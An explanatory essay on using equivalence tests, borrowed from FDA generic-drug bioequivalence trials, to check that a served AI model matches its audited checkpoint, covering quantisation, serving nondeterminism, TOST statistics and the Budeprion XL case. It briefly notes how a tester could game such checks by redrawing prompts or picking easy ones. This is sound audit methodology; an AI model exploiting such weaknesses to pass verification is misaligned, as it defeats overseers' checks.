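# Equivalence testing for checking that a deployed AI model matches the audited one

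## The audited model and the model people use

Equivalence testing is a branch of statistics for showing that two things differ by less than an amount that matters. It is best known for its use in medicine, where a company selling a generic drug shows that it behaves in the body closely enough like the original, instead of repeating the original's clinical trials. The regulator presumes that the two drugs differ until the company provides data showing otherwise. Artificial intelligence now has a similar problem. A safety audit examines one version of a model, while the public often uses another, such as a compressed version, an imitation, or the same model on different machines. The audit's findings apply to the public's version only if the two match, and somebody has to show that they do.

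A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of them at one moment. Developers save many checkpoints. Anthropic, for example, takes "snapshots" at various points in training, and the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used the final one unless the company specified otherwise. The audited checkpoint is the exact set of weights that was evaluated. The served model is whatever answers users, and it includes more than weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) specifies it by its architecture and weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. Software and hardware also affect its output.

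Developers acknowledge that the model they test can differ from the one people use. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) warned that exact figures for the production model might vary with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that the tests were largely not tests of o1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that older models' launch scores reflect the versions evaluated then, and that later versions may score differently.

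### Three changes on the way to the user

Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 is a convenient example because anyone may download and run it. The Chinese developer Qwen released the model, which has 235 billion weights, in July 2025. The original stores its weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Willison, in *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*, gives the size of its files as 437.91 GB and that of an official 8-bit version as 220.20 GB.

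The 8-bit version is made by quantisation, which means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. In effect, this rounds each weight to the nearest value that the coarser format can hold. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507-NVFP4* (2025) is a 4-bit version of the same model and needs about 75% less disk space and memory than the original. That saving is the reason for quantising, and for many users it decides whether they can run the model at all. Quantisation also makes it less clear which version was tested. On the page where Qwen offers the 8-bit version, the column of benchmark scores is labelled with the original model's name.

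In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for instance, is a Qwen model with seven billion weights that was trained on the outputs of R1, a far larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A distilled model's weights don't correspond to those of the larger model, so an engineer can only compare how the two behave, whereas a quantised model's weights are rounded copies of the original's and can be compared with them directly.

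A provider can also serve the same weights with different software or on different chips. This is usually harmless, but Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's serving system that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Smaller differences can matter too. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran over two calendar days, the date change alone made outputs diverge on up to 37.60% of prompts.

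Users rarely learn that a provider has changed the model it serves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons a provider might do so: to run the model faster, to block newly discovered ways around its safety training, to save money with a quantised version, or to handle peak traffic with a lighter model.

### From raw scores to a token or a verdict

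A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which sharpens the distribution when low and flattens it when high. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 49.0%, 44.4% and 6.6%. The serving program then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates, or always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Users select greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero.

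Greedy decoding can hide large changes in a model's probabilities. If a change to the model raises the first logit from 2.0 to 5.0, the first token's probability rises from 49% to 95%, but the user sees exactly the same text. If the first two logits swap values instead, the text changes even though the probabilities hardly move.

A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability. For the two most likely tokens above, the values are about −0.71 and −0.81. At T = 1, the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two logits, so the conversion loses little information. Some providers return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers.

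Classifiers also end by turning scores into a choice, but with fewer options. A filter that screens requests for dangerous content might give a request a score of 0.62 and block anything above 0.5. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 would reverse the filter's decision, even though a much larger drop from 0.95 to 0.55 would not. Karvonen and colleagues check providers with a similar rule. They compute one statistic from many tokens and flag the provider if the statistic exceeds a threshold they set beforehand from trusted runs.

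Pre-threshold outputs are the numbers a model produces before they are turned into a decision by applying a cut-off, choosing the top token or drawing at random. They include logits, probabilities and classifier scores.

### Four meanings of "the same function"

The strictest meaning of a match is bit-for-bit identity. Under the definition for serving systems in *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must produce logits that agree bit for bit at every position when the model and configuration are fixed.

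A looser standard requires the two models' probabilities to match within a tolerance. The tester chooses a measure of distance between their probabilities, or log-probabilities, and sets a maximum allowed distance. The result depends on that maximum, which has no natural value.

The tester may instead ask only for the same decisions. Benchmarks usually mark an answer right or wrong, and churn is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) calls these items flips. A small tolerance on probabilities does not guarantee low churn. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one model answering the same question twice. In one run it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in the other, "have" led with 46.65% to 46.64%. Neither probability changed by more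 than about three points, but the greedy choice changed from "know" to "have". Churn also misses some differences between wrong answers, because it counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one is harmless and the other dangerous.

In the loosest sense, two models match if they have the same average score. If b of N items go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, churn, the share of verdicts that change, is (b + c)/N, but accuracy falls by (b − c)/N. With 1,000 questions, 50 losses and 50 gains, a tenth of the verdicts change and the average stays the same. Averages also hide differences between tasks. In the scores that Red Hat AI published for its 4-bit Qwen3, the average over one suite of six tests went from 80.50 to 79.97, and over another suite of five from 60.33 to 60.93. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, the score fell from 94.2 to 89.2.

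### Why identical weights can give different outputs

Even an unmodified model does not always give the same output when it is run twice on the same input. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition. On a machine that keeps three digits, which is about the precision of the BF16 number format, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order of additions can therefore change the result, and a language model performs an enormous number of them.

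Horace He traced the variation in order from one request to the next to batching in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), divide up their sums differently for small batches and large ones. The rounding in each user's request therefore depends on how busy the server is. He rejected the common explanation that the GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, because a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time.

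The Qwen3 model described above shows this effect. Thinking Machines Lab sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, so the completions diverge further.

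Here both continuations are true, but the same mechanism can change test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations; with 32-bit arithmetic it was zero. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. Models that do not write out long reasoning also varied much less (1.92 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Still, these figures give a rough idea of the noise floor, which is the difference a tester measures when comparing a model with itself. A gap between the audited checkpoint and the served model is evidence of a change only if it exceeds that floor.

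Deterministic kernels add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, which removes this source of noise. With them, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical, but they run more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller Qwen model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34.35% slowdown for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program. The slowdown can be far larger for single operations, and *CoRun* (2026) reports an overhead of 36.2 times for one matrix multiplication.

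Deterministic modes also guarantee less than their name suggests. Qin and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode and the equivalent in vLLM, another popular serving program, by varying the batch, how the server splits long prompts, and its reuse of earlier computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched on all 784 pairs of logit vectors. On Gemma3-4B, a Google model, it matched on none of the 90 pairs that tested prompt splitting, and SGLang's mode failed on some pairs in every category. Results can also differ between GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications with a standard 32-bit method on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and none gave the same bits on all three. Their own kernels did, but these cover only the model's linear layers.

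Deterministic kernels make a model's outputs repeatable, but they don't ensure that it is the audited model. A badly quantised model running on them will make the same mistakes every time. If the auditor and provider run the same software on the same hardware, however, deterministic kernels remove the noise from the comparison, and the auditor can simply check whether the outputs are equal. Karvonen and colleagues expect real deployments to remain too varied for that, so auditors would need statistical tests.

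### Why "no difference found" does not mean "the same"

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data make it hard to believe. In a difference test, the null hypothesis is that the two models are the same. Kübler and colleagues, for example, start by assuming that a compressed model is as accurate as the original and look for evidence that it is worse. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false alarm, and testers conventionally limit the rate of this error to 5%. The opposite error is keeping a false null hypothesis. Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, which in a difference test is the chance of detecting a real difference.

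Suppose the audited checkpoint refuses every request of a certain harmful kind. A tester sends ten such requests to the served model, and it complies with four. Kübler and colleagues' test counts only the items on which the models disagree, and its null hypothesis is that each model is equally likely to have done worse on each of those items. Under that hypothesis, the served model would do worse on all four with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. This is above 5%, so the tester reports no significant difference despite the four harmful responses.

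Significance requires at least five failures (p = 1/32, or 3.1%). If the served model's true rate of compliance with harmful requests is 10%, ten prompts will produce at least five failures about once in 600 attempts. The test's power is 15% at a true rate of 30%, and only 62% at a rate of 50%. A perfect result is also weak evidence, because a model that complies with one harmful request in ten will refuse ten in a row 35% of the time.

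A tester who hopes to find no difference has the best chance with few prompts. A careful tester has the opposite problem, because with enough data a difference test will flag changes that nobody cares about, such as a new type of GPU. Kübler and colleagues can detect a 0.3% drop in accuracy, and Chauvin and colleagues can detect a single step of further training.

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. It starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least a stated amount, called the equivalence margin, and the tester must collect enough data to reject that assumption. The standard version, known as two one-sided tests, requires the tester to rule out a difference that large in both directions. Suppose the margin is five percentage points and the audited model always refuses harmful requests. A deployed model that failed to refuse 5% of them would still refuse ten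 in a row 60% of the time, so ten refusals do not establish a match. Fifty-nine refusals in a row would, at the usual 5% error rate, if the tester drew the prompts at random from the population of requests that matters.

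## The generic-drug trial and the two one-sided tests

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, but the body may absorb a different amount from a different tablet, or absorb it faster or slower. *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out what a company must show the agency in an ANDA, the application to sell a generic. The FDA uses an equivalence test and calls two products bioequivalent if they pass. The statute requires that the rate and extent of absorption "do not show a significant difference" from the original's. Read literally, that describes a difference test, which a generic would nearly always pass if the trial were small enough.

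Makers of brand-name drugs run these trials too. *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), an FDA draft guidance, lists among their uses comparing the tablet a company plans to sell with the one it used in its clinical trials, and comparing a reformulated drug with the version the agency first approved. These two uses are the closest to comparing a served model with the audited checkpoint.

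### What the trial measures

In the usual design, called a crossover, every volunteer takes both products on separate occasions, in random order. A washout period of at least five half-lives separates the two doses, so only about 3% of the first dose is left when the second is given. A half-life is the time the body needs to remove half of the drug. The FDA's *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), the US edition of an international guideline, recommends single doses in healthy adults and requires usable data from at least 12 of them. *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* (Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud, 2014) cites a survey of 12 years of submissions to the FDA in which trials had between 12 and 170 volunteers, and puts the typical number below 60.

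Under the international guideline, the generic used in the trial should also usually come from a batch of at least 100,000 units or a tenth of production scale, whichever is greater. A company therefore can't easily win approval with a few carefully made tablets and then sell something else.

After each dose, staff draw blood repeatedly and measure the drug's concentration, which rises to a peak and then falls. Statisticians take two numbers from the curve of concentration over time. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure, and Cmax is the peak concentration. The company has to show equivalence on both measures because two tablets can deliver the same total while one releases the drug faster and produces a much higher peak.

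### Why the comparison uses logarithms

Total exposure depends on the person as well as the tablet. In the FDA's simple model,

AUC = F × D / CL

where D is the dose, F is the fraction of it that the body absorbs, and CL is clearance, the rate at which that person's body removes the drug. Someone with half the clearance has twice the exposure from the same tablet. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

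ln AUC = ln F + ln D − ln CL

If the same person takes equal doses of both products and clears them at the same rate, subtracting the original's logarithm from the generic's removes D and CL. This leaves ln F for the generic minus ln F for the original, which is the difference between the tablets. This is the advantage of a crossover over a trial in which separate groups take the two products.

Another reason to use the log scale is that doctors care more about proportions than absolute amounts, and a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. In 1991 an FDA advisory committee recommended making the ratio the main comparison. The log scale also helps because exposure measurements tend to be skewed, with a few very high values, and their logarithms are usually closer to the bell-shaped distribution that the statistical tests assume.

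For each measure, a statistician calculates a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's. The averages are geometric means, calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back. The generic passes if every measure's interval lies entirely between 80.00% and 125.00%. These limits are symmetric around zero on the log scale, at −0.2231 and +0.2231.

### Deriving the two one-sided tests

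The argument behind this rule comes from Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, starts by writing the hypotheses as intervals. Let δ be the true difference between the average logarithms, generic minus original, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the lower and upper limits of what counts as equivalent:

H₀: δ ≤ θ₁ or δ ≥ θ₂

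H₁: θ₁ < δ < θ₂

The null hypothesis H₀ is that the products are not equivalent. If the company fails to reject H₀, it hasn't shown that they are equivalent, but this doesn't prove that they differ. A better trial of the same two products might still show equivalence.

H₀ has two parts, and a separate one-sided test deals with each. Both tests use the observed difference d and its standard error SE, which measures how far d is likely to stray from δ by chance:

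t₁ = (d − θ₁) / SE

t₂ = (θ₂ − d) / SE

The first number is how many standard errors d lies above the lower limit, and the second is how many it lies below the upper limit. Each must be at least t, a critical value from a standard table. If δ were exactly on a limit, the number for that limit would reach t only 5% of the time. The products are declared equivalent if both tests succeed, which is why the procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST.

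Multiplying each condition by SE and rearranging gives

d − t × SE ≥ θ₁ and d + t × SE ≤ θ₂

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a confidence interval around d. Each end leaves out 5%, so it is a 90% interval. Checking whether this interval fits between the limits is the same as running both tests at 5%, so the FDA's rule is equivalent to TOST. A 95% interval would correspond to running each test at 2.5%.

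Researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter, but TOST doesn't require this because a company must pass both tests. If passing either of two independent tests were enough to announce a discovery, and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be almost 10%. Now suppose that TOST is used on a generic whose true ratio is 75%. The upper test will almost certainly succeed, correctly, since 75% is below 125%. The generic can pass only if the lower test wrongly succeeds, which happens less than 5% of the time, and requiring the upper test to succeed too can only reduce that chance. Because the true ratio can't be both below 80% and above 125%, at most one of the two tests can wrongly succeed. Schuirmann's calculations confirm that the error rate never exceeds the chosen level and is far below it in very imprecise trials.

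That guarantee applies only to a single trial. A company whose product was exactly at the limit would have a better-than-even chance of passing at least once if it ran 14 trials. The FDA therefore requires applicants to submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including failed ones. In its draft statistical guidance, the agency also rules out adding volunteers after analyzing the data unless the original trial design provided for it. A provider comparing two AI models would need similar rules, because it could otherwise keep drawing new prompts until one set gave the result it wanted.

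### Three worked trials

Each person in a crossover supplies one measurement of each product. If repeated measurements in the same person have a standard deviation of s on the log scale, the difference between two of them has a variance of 2s². Averaging over n people divides that by n, so

SE = s × √(2/n)

Trial reports usually give within-person variation as a percentage, the coefficient of variation (CV). Rearranging a formula from Shen and colleagues gives s = √ln(1 + CV²). A CV of 20% corresponds to s = 0.198, and a CV of 30% to s = 0.294.

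In a trial with 24 people, a variation of 20% and an observed ratio of 0.95, the standard error is 0.198 × √(2/24) = 0.057, and d is ln 0.95 = −0.051. The test statistic is (−0.051 + 0.223) / 0.057 = 3.0 for the lower test and 4.8 for the upper test. The critical value with 24 people is 1.72, so both tests succeed and the generic passes. The 90% interval runs from 86% to 105%.

Suppose the observed ratio is again 0.95, but the variation is 30% and only 12 people take part. The standard error doubles to 0.120. The upper test gives 2.3 and succeeds, but the lower test gives 1.4, which is less than the critical value of 1.81 for a trial of this size. The interval runs from 76% to 118%. A difference test isn't significant either, since the observed difference is less than half a standard error, so the trial has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. It could have passed only if the observed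 ratio had been within about 0.6% of 1.

With 100 people, a variation of 20% and an observed ratio of 0.93, the standard error is 0.028 and the interval runs from 89% to 97%. A difference test rejects equality (p = 0.01), because the observed difference is 2.6 standard errors from zero. TOST also succeeds, because the interval is well inside the FDA's limits. The generic does seem to deliver a little less of the drug, but the shortfall is too small to matter by the FDA's standard.

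| People | Within-person variation | Observed ratio | 90% interval | Difference test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20% | 0.95 | 86% to 105% | No difference found | Equivalent |
| 12 | 30% | 0.95 | 76% to 118% | No difference found | Not shown |
| 100 | 20% | 0.93 | 89% to 97% | Different | Equivalent |

The two tests check different things, so all these combinations are possible. A difference test gives the same result for the 24-person and 12-person trials, although only the larger one gives a patient useful information.

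Statisticians can calculate how many people a trial needs before it starts. According to Shen and colleagues, a 24-person trial with 20% variation has a 97% chance of passing if the two products are identical, 90% if their true averages differ by 5% and 70% if they differ by 10%. With s = 0.30, about the variation in the 12-person trial, a company would need 38 people for an 80% chance of passing, even if the true difference were only 4%. The FDA recommends planning for at least an 80% chance. Because an inconclusive result hurts the company, it has a reason to run a large enough trial.

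The calculation needs only an estimate, its standard error and a margin, so researchers can apply it to other quantities, including the difference in accuracy between an original and a quantised model.

### The power approach, which punished precision

Before TOST, statisticians commonly used a method that Schuirmann calls the power approach. They ran an ordinary difference test at the 5% level. If the difference was statistically significant, the products failed. Otherwise, the statisticians estimated the test's power to detect a difference as large as the margin, and declared the products equivalent if the estimate was at least 80%.

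The second step helped stop companies from passing by running tiny trials, as intended, but the method still began from the wrong null hypothesis. Schuirmann gives an example with a margin of 20 units in either direction and an observed difference of 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference isn't statistically significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the products pass. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant and the products fail, even though the second study is stronger evidence that the true difference is below 20.

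TOST reverses both verdicts. Schuirmann's example has a critical value of 1.81, so with a standard error of 6 the interval extends to 10 + 1.81 × 6 = 20.9 and crosses the margin. With a standard error of 2 it extends only to 13.6. Greater precision allows a larger observed difference to pass TOST, whereas the power approach requires a smaller one, and a perfectly precise study would pass only if the difference were exactly zero. This is why the 100-person trial above would fail under the power approach.

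Schuirmann also compared the two methods' error rates. The power approach's risk of passing inequivalent products varied with the precision of the study, which nobody knows exactly in advance. Many users believed the risk was 5%, the level of the difference test, and others thought it was 20%, because they required 80% power. The highest actual risk was 6.05% with 10 degrees of freedom (about 12 people), 9.58% with 40 and 11.88% with 100, and it would approach 20% in ever larger studies. In very precise studies the risk was almost zero, but the power approach also rejected equivalent products. In one such case, it passed identical products 95% of the time but almost never passed products that differed by 60% of the margin.

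One weakness of TOST is that it is very cautious when a study is imprecise. In one insensitive design that Schuirmann examined, two identical products had less than a 25% chance of passing, though under the power approach they had practically none. The statisticians Walter Hauck and Sharon Anderson had proposed a more lenient test, which uses the difference between the two one-sided p-values instead of the larger one. Schuirmann objected that a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, which are very weak evidence against either limit, would get 0.04 and pass. He thought an inadequate study should have no chance of establishing equivalence. But he accepted that their test has advantages in moderately imprecise studies, and suggested that a compromise between the two tests might be best.

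### Who sets the margin

Statistics can't determine how large a difference matters. Schuirmann says that decision should be made by experts in medicine and in how the body handles drugs, "not by the statistician!" The FDA likewise says its usual limits, which it applies to a broad range of drugs, are based on "a clinical judgment" that a product outside them should not reach the market.

The limits of 0.80 and 1.25 come from an older rule of plus or minus 20%, common when Schuirmann wrote, which allowed ratios from 0.80 to 1.20. Those older limits are uneven on a log scale, since the logarithm of 0.80 is 0.223 below zero and that of 1.20 is 0.182 above it. The result can also depend on which product is the reference. If a generic delivers 80% as much of the drug as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic, which is above the old limit of 1.20. Raising the upper limit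 to 1.25 makes the rule the same in both directions.

The whole confidence interval has to fit inside the limits, not just the observed ratio, so the limits don't mean that a generic may deliver 20% less of the drug, as people sometimes assume. In a trial with 24 people and 20% variation, the observed ratio must be between about 88% and 113%. A generic whose true ratio was 80% would pass at most one time in 20. Real generics are usually much closer to the original than the rule requires. In the survey that Shen and colleagues cite, the average difference was 3.56% for total exposure and 4.35% for peak concentration.

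A single margin doesn't suit every drug, and the FDA makes two kinds of exception. In May 2026 it issued the final version of its guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), replacing a version from 2001. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) lists more detail on both exceptions among the changes from the draft. The constants below are from the draft.

The stricter rules are for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, for which a small change in the amount absorbed can make a dose harmful or useless. The generic must pass the ordinary 80.00% to 125.00% test and a second test whose limits are proportional to how much the original varies from dose to dose in the same person, so the limits are tight if the original is very consistent. The maker must also show that the generic's within-person standard deviation is less than 2.5 times the original's.

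Highly variable drugs get looser limits because the ordinary limits would require very large trials. The FDA calls a drug highly variable if its measurements vary by 30% or more within the same person and it doesn't have a narrow therapeutic index. Shen and colleagues calculate that under the ordinary limits, even a generic within 1% of the original would need a trial of 90 people for an 80% chance of passing if s = 0.5, and 172 people if s = 0.7.

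For these drugs, the FDA scales the margin to the original's variability. If the original's within-person standard deviation s is at least 0.294, the allowed difference on the log scale is

(ln 1.25 / 0.25) × s ≈ 0.893 × s

At a variation of 30%, this gives limits of about 77% to 130%, and at 50% about 66% to 152%. The observed ratio must still be between 80% and 125%, so a company can't use the wider limits to sell a product that is clearly off target. The formula also creates a jump at the cut-off, with limits of 80% to 125% just below it and limits several points wider just above it.

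To use scaled limits, a company has to give at least some volunteers the original more than once. In the FDA's preferred design, each person takes both products twice, in alternating order. The repeated doses show how much the original differs from itself, which is the drug equivalent of a noise floor. The rationale for scaling is that patients on the original already experience this much variation. But noisy measurements also make the test easier to pass, so the FDA tells applicants to make sure that a few extreme values haven't inflated the original's apparent variability. An AI tester who set the margin as a multiple of the noise floor would face the same problem, because a badly controlled comparison of the audited checkpoint with itself would make it easier for the served model to pass.

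### Average, population and individual bioequivalence

So far equivalence has meant that two averages are close, which the FDA calls average bioequivalence. A generic that meets this standard can still vary more from tablet to tablet than the original drug, or suit some people and not others. The agency's 2001 guidance therefore introduced two further criteria.

Population bioequivalence compares the spread of the measurements as well as their average. One can think of it as asking whether somebody on the generic differs much more from somebody on the original than two people on the original differ from each other. The criterion is

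(δ² + generic's variance − original's variance) / original's variance

and the result must be below a fixed limit. For originals with very little variability, a constant replaces the variance in the denominator.

Individual bioequivalence concerns the effect of switching products on each patient. Suppose half of all patients absorb 25% more from the generic than from the original, and the other half absorb 20% less. These differences cancel exactly on the log scale, so the average ratio is 100% and a large enough trial will establish average bioequivalence. Yet every patient who switches absorbs a noticeably different amount. Statisticians call this a subject-by-formulation interaction and measure it by how much the difference between a patient's averages on the two products varies across patients. Similarly, a model's average benchmark score can stay the same while its results on individual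 questions change.

Despite these advantages, regulators mostly returned to the average criterion. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends it for the standard trial designs. According to the 2022 draft, regulators were not using the individual criterion and used the population criterion mainly for certain laboratory tests. *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists the average and population criteria among the topics of the final statistical guidance, but not the individual one.

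The alternatives to comparing averages have some clear practical disadvantages, though the draft doesn't explain why the average prevailed. An ordinary crossover, with one dose of each product, is enough to compare averages. To separate a person's lasting response to a product from day-to-day variation, researchers have to give each person both products repeatedly, which means more visits and more dropouts. Estimates of variance are also much less reliable than estimates of averages in a trial of a few dozen people.

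Combining averages and variances in one number also lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on the other. The FDA's limit for population bioequivalence in laboratory tests is 2.089. If the original and the generic both have a variance of 0.01, the formula allows the generic's average to be up to about 16% higher. The allowance grows to 17% if the generic's variance is half as large, and shrinks to 11% if its variance is twice as large. The formula therefore fixes how much extra error in the average is allowed in return for greater consistency, although whether a patient would accept that trade is a medical question.

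Regulators therefore chose the average criterion at least partly because it is cheap and easy to interpret, but it still can't detect opposite changes that cancel. The FDA's rules on outliers give some protection against this. A volunteer with a very unusual result may belong to a small group for whom the products aren't equivalent, so a company may drop that person's data only if records made at the time show a breach of the trial's protocol. Measuring changes item by item is far easier with models than with people, because running a model again on the same prompt costs little. AI testers can therefore repeat each item to separate real changes from noise.

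### Could the trial have found a difference?

Two drugs can pass an equivalence test even if neither works. Suppose a trial compares two creams for a rash that clears up by itself in 90% of patients. If each group has 400 patients and 90% of them recover, the 90% confidence interval for the difference is about 3.5 percentage points either way. The creams would pass with a margin of, say, ten points, but so would a cream with no active ingredient.

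Assay sensitivity is a study's ability to reveal a difference if there is one. It differs from power. A trial with too few people produces a wide interval and fails TOST, so the problem is visible in the result. But a trial that measures the wrong thing, or measures it where every product performs alike, can produce a narrow interval around zero and pass, and adding patients only makes that misleading result more precise.

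Products such as skin creams, antacids and some inhalers act where the patient applies or takes them, so blood levels may be a poor measure of their effect. Companies may instead compare how well patients recover. For these trials, the FDA recommends a third group that gets a placebo. The generic and the original must be equivalent to each other, and each must do significantly better than the placebo. This shows that both products work and that the trial can detect differences at low doses, where a weak product would show up. In the rash example, neither cream would beat the placebo, so the trial would not count.

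Trials based on blood levels don't normally include a placebo, since a drug-free tablet would obviously leave no drug in the blood. Instead, the FDA's international guideline specifies conditions that make differences between products easier to see. In healthy volunteers, factors other than the tablets cause less variation. Single doses reveal differences in absorption more clearly than repeated ones, and most ordinary tablets are tested on an empty stomach for the same reason. But food can affect some formulations differently, so two products that match in fasting volunteers may not match after a meal. For these high-risk products, the company has to show equivalence both fasting and after a meal.

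A comparison of AI models needs assay sensitivity just as much. If a tester chooses only prompts that almost any model would answer the same way, a badly altered model will pass with a very narrow interval. The closest equivalent to a placebo group would be a model the tester has deliberately damaged, for example by removing some of its safety training. If the test can't distinguish that model from the audited checkpoint, a pass is only weak evidence that the deployed model matches the audited one.

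The guideline generally calls for testing the highest strength that the company plans to sell, but it may allow a lower one if the highest would be unsafe for healthy volunteers. Testing a lower strength means assuming that the result also holds at the higher one, an assumption that failed for the antidepressant Budeprion XL.

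## Budeprion XL: equivalence shown at one dose and assumed at another

Budeprion XL was a generic version of Wellbutrin XL, a once-a-day tablet of the antidepressant bupropion. Impax Laboratories made it and Teva sold it. The FDA approved the 300 mg tablet on December 15, 2006, according to its notice withdrawing that approval, *Impax Laboratories Inc Withdrawal of Approval of Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release Tablets* (2013). The trials before approval compared the 150 mg tablets of the two products, and nobody had compared the 300 mg tablets in people.

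### Why the FDA accepted trials of the weaker tablet

The FDA usually prefers testing at the highest strength, but it made an exception for bupropion because it feared that 300 mg could cause seizures in healthy volunteers. The agency calls this "waiving up" (Gaffney, 2014, *FDA Formally Withdraws Approval for Second Generic Version of Popular Antidepressant*).

The FDA's *Draft Guidance on Bupropion Hydrochloride* lists three conditions for skipping human trials of the 300 mg tablet. The 150 mg tablets had to be bioequivalent in people. The generic's strengths had to contain the same ingredients in similar proportions. Every strength also had to give acceptable results in dissolution tests, which measure how quickly a tablet releases its drug into a liquid.

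The reasoning can be written as an equation. Let R be the generic's average exposure divided by the original's at a given strength, and let G and B be the number of times exposure rises between the 150 mg and 300 mg tablets of the generic and the brand:

R₃₀₀ = R₁₅₀ × G / B

If exposure doubles for both products, G and B cancel and the ratio at 300 mg is the same as at 150 mg. The human trials measured only R₁₅₀. The evidence on ingredients and dissolution made it plausible that G and B were equal, but no trial had measured either of them for these products. The FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence*, published in April 2008, states openly that the agency did not expect the drug's profile in the blood to differ between the two doses.

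The 150 mg tablet passed, but only narrowly on peak concentration in fasting volunteers. The generic's peak was 89% of Wellbutrin XL's, with a 90% confidence interval of 80.3% to 98.2%, just above the minimum of 80%. The generic also reached its peak after two to three hours, compared with five to six for Wellbutrin XL. The FDA sets no limits on the time to peak, so this difference didn't affect the result.

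### Complaints and the FDA's first answer

In the first half of 2007, the FDA received 85 reports of problems from patients who had switched from Wellbutrin XL 300 mg to Budeprion XL 300 mg. In 78 of them the antidepressant had stopped working. More than half of the patients who switched back said they improved.

ConsumerLab.com, a company that tests health products, bought the 300 mg tablets and ran a dissolution test. Its account, *Five Years After ConsumerLab.com Reported a Problem* (2012), gives the results from October 2007. Budeprion released 34% of its drug in the first two hours, while Wellbutrin released 8%. After four hours, Budeprion had released nearly half and Wellbutrin 25%. According to The Medical Letter's *Budeprion XL 300 Has Been Withdrawn* (2012), Budeprion used a matrix to slow the drug's release, while Wellbutrin used a membrane.

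In its 2008 review, the FDA defended the generic mainly by arguing that the 150 mg trials had met the usual limits and that the earlier peak didn't matter. The peak was similar to that of Wellbutrin SR, an older version known to work. But patients take Wellbutrin SR twice a day, so it isn't a very close precedent for a tablet that has to last 24 hours.

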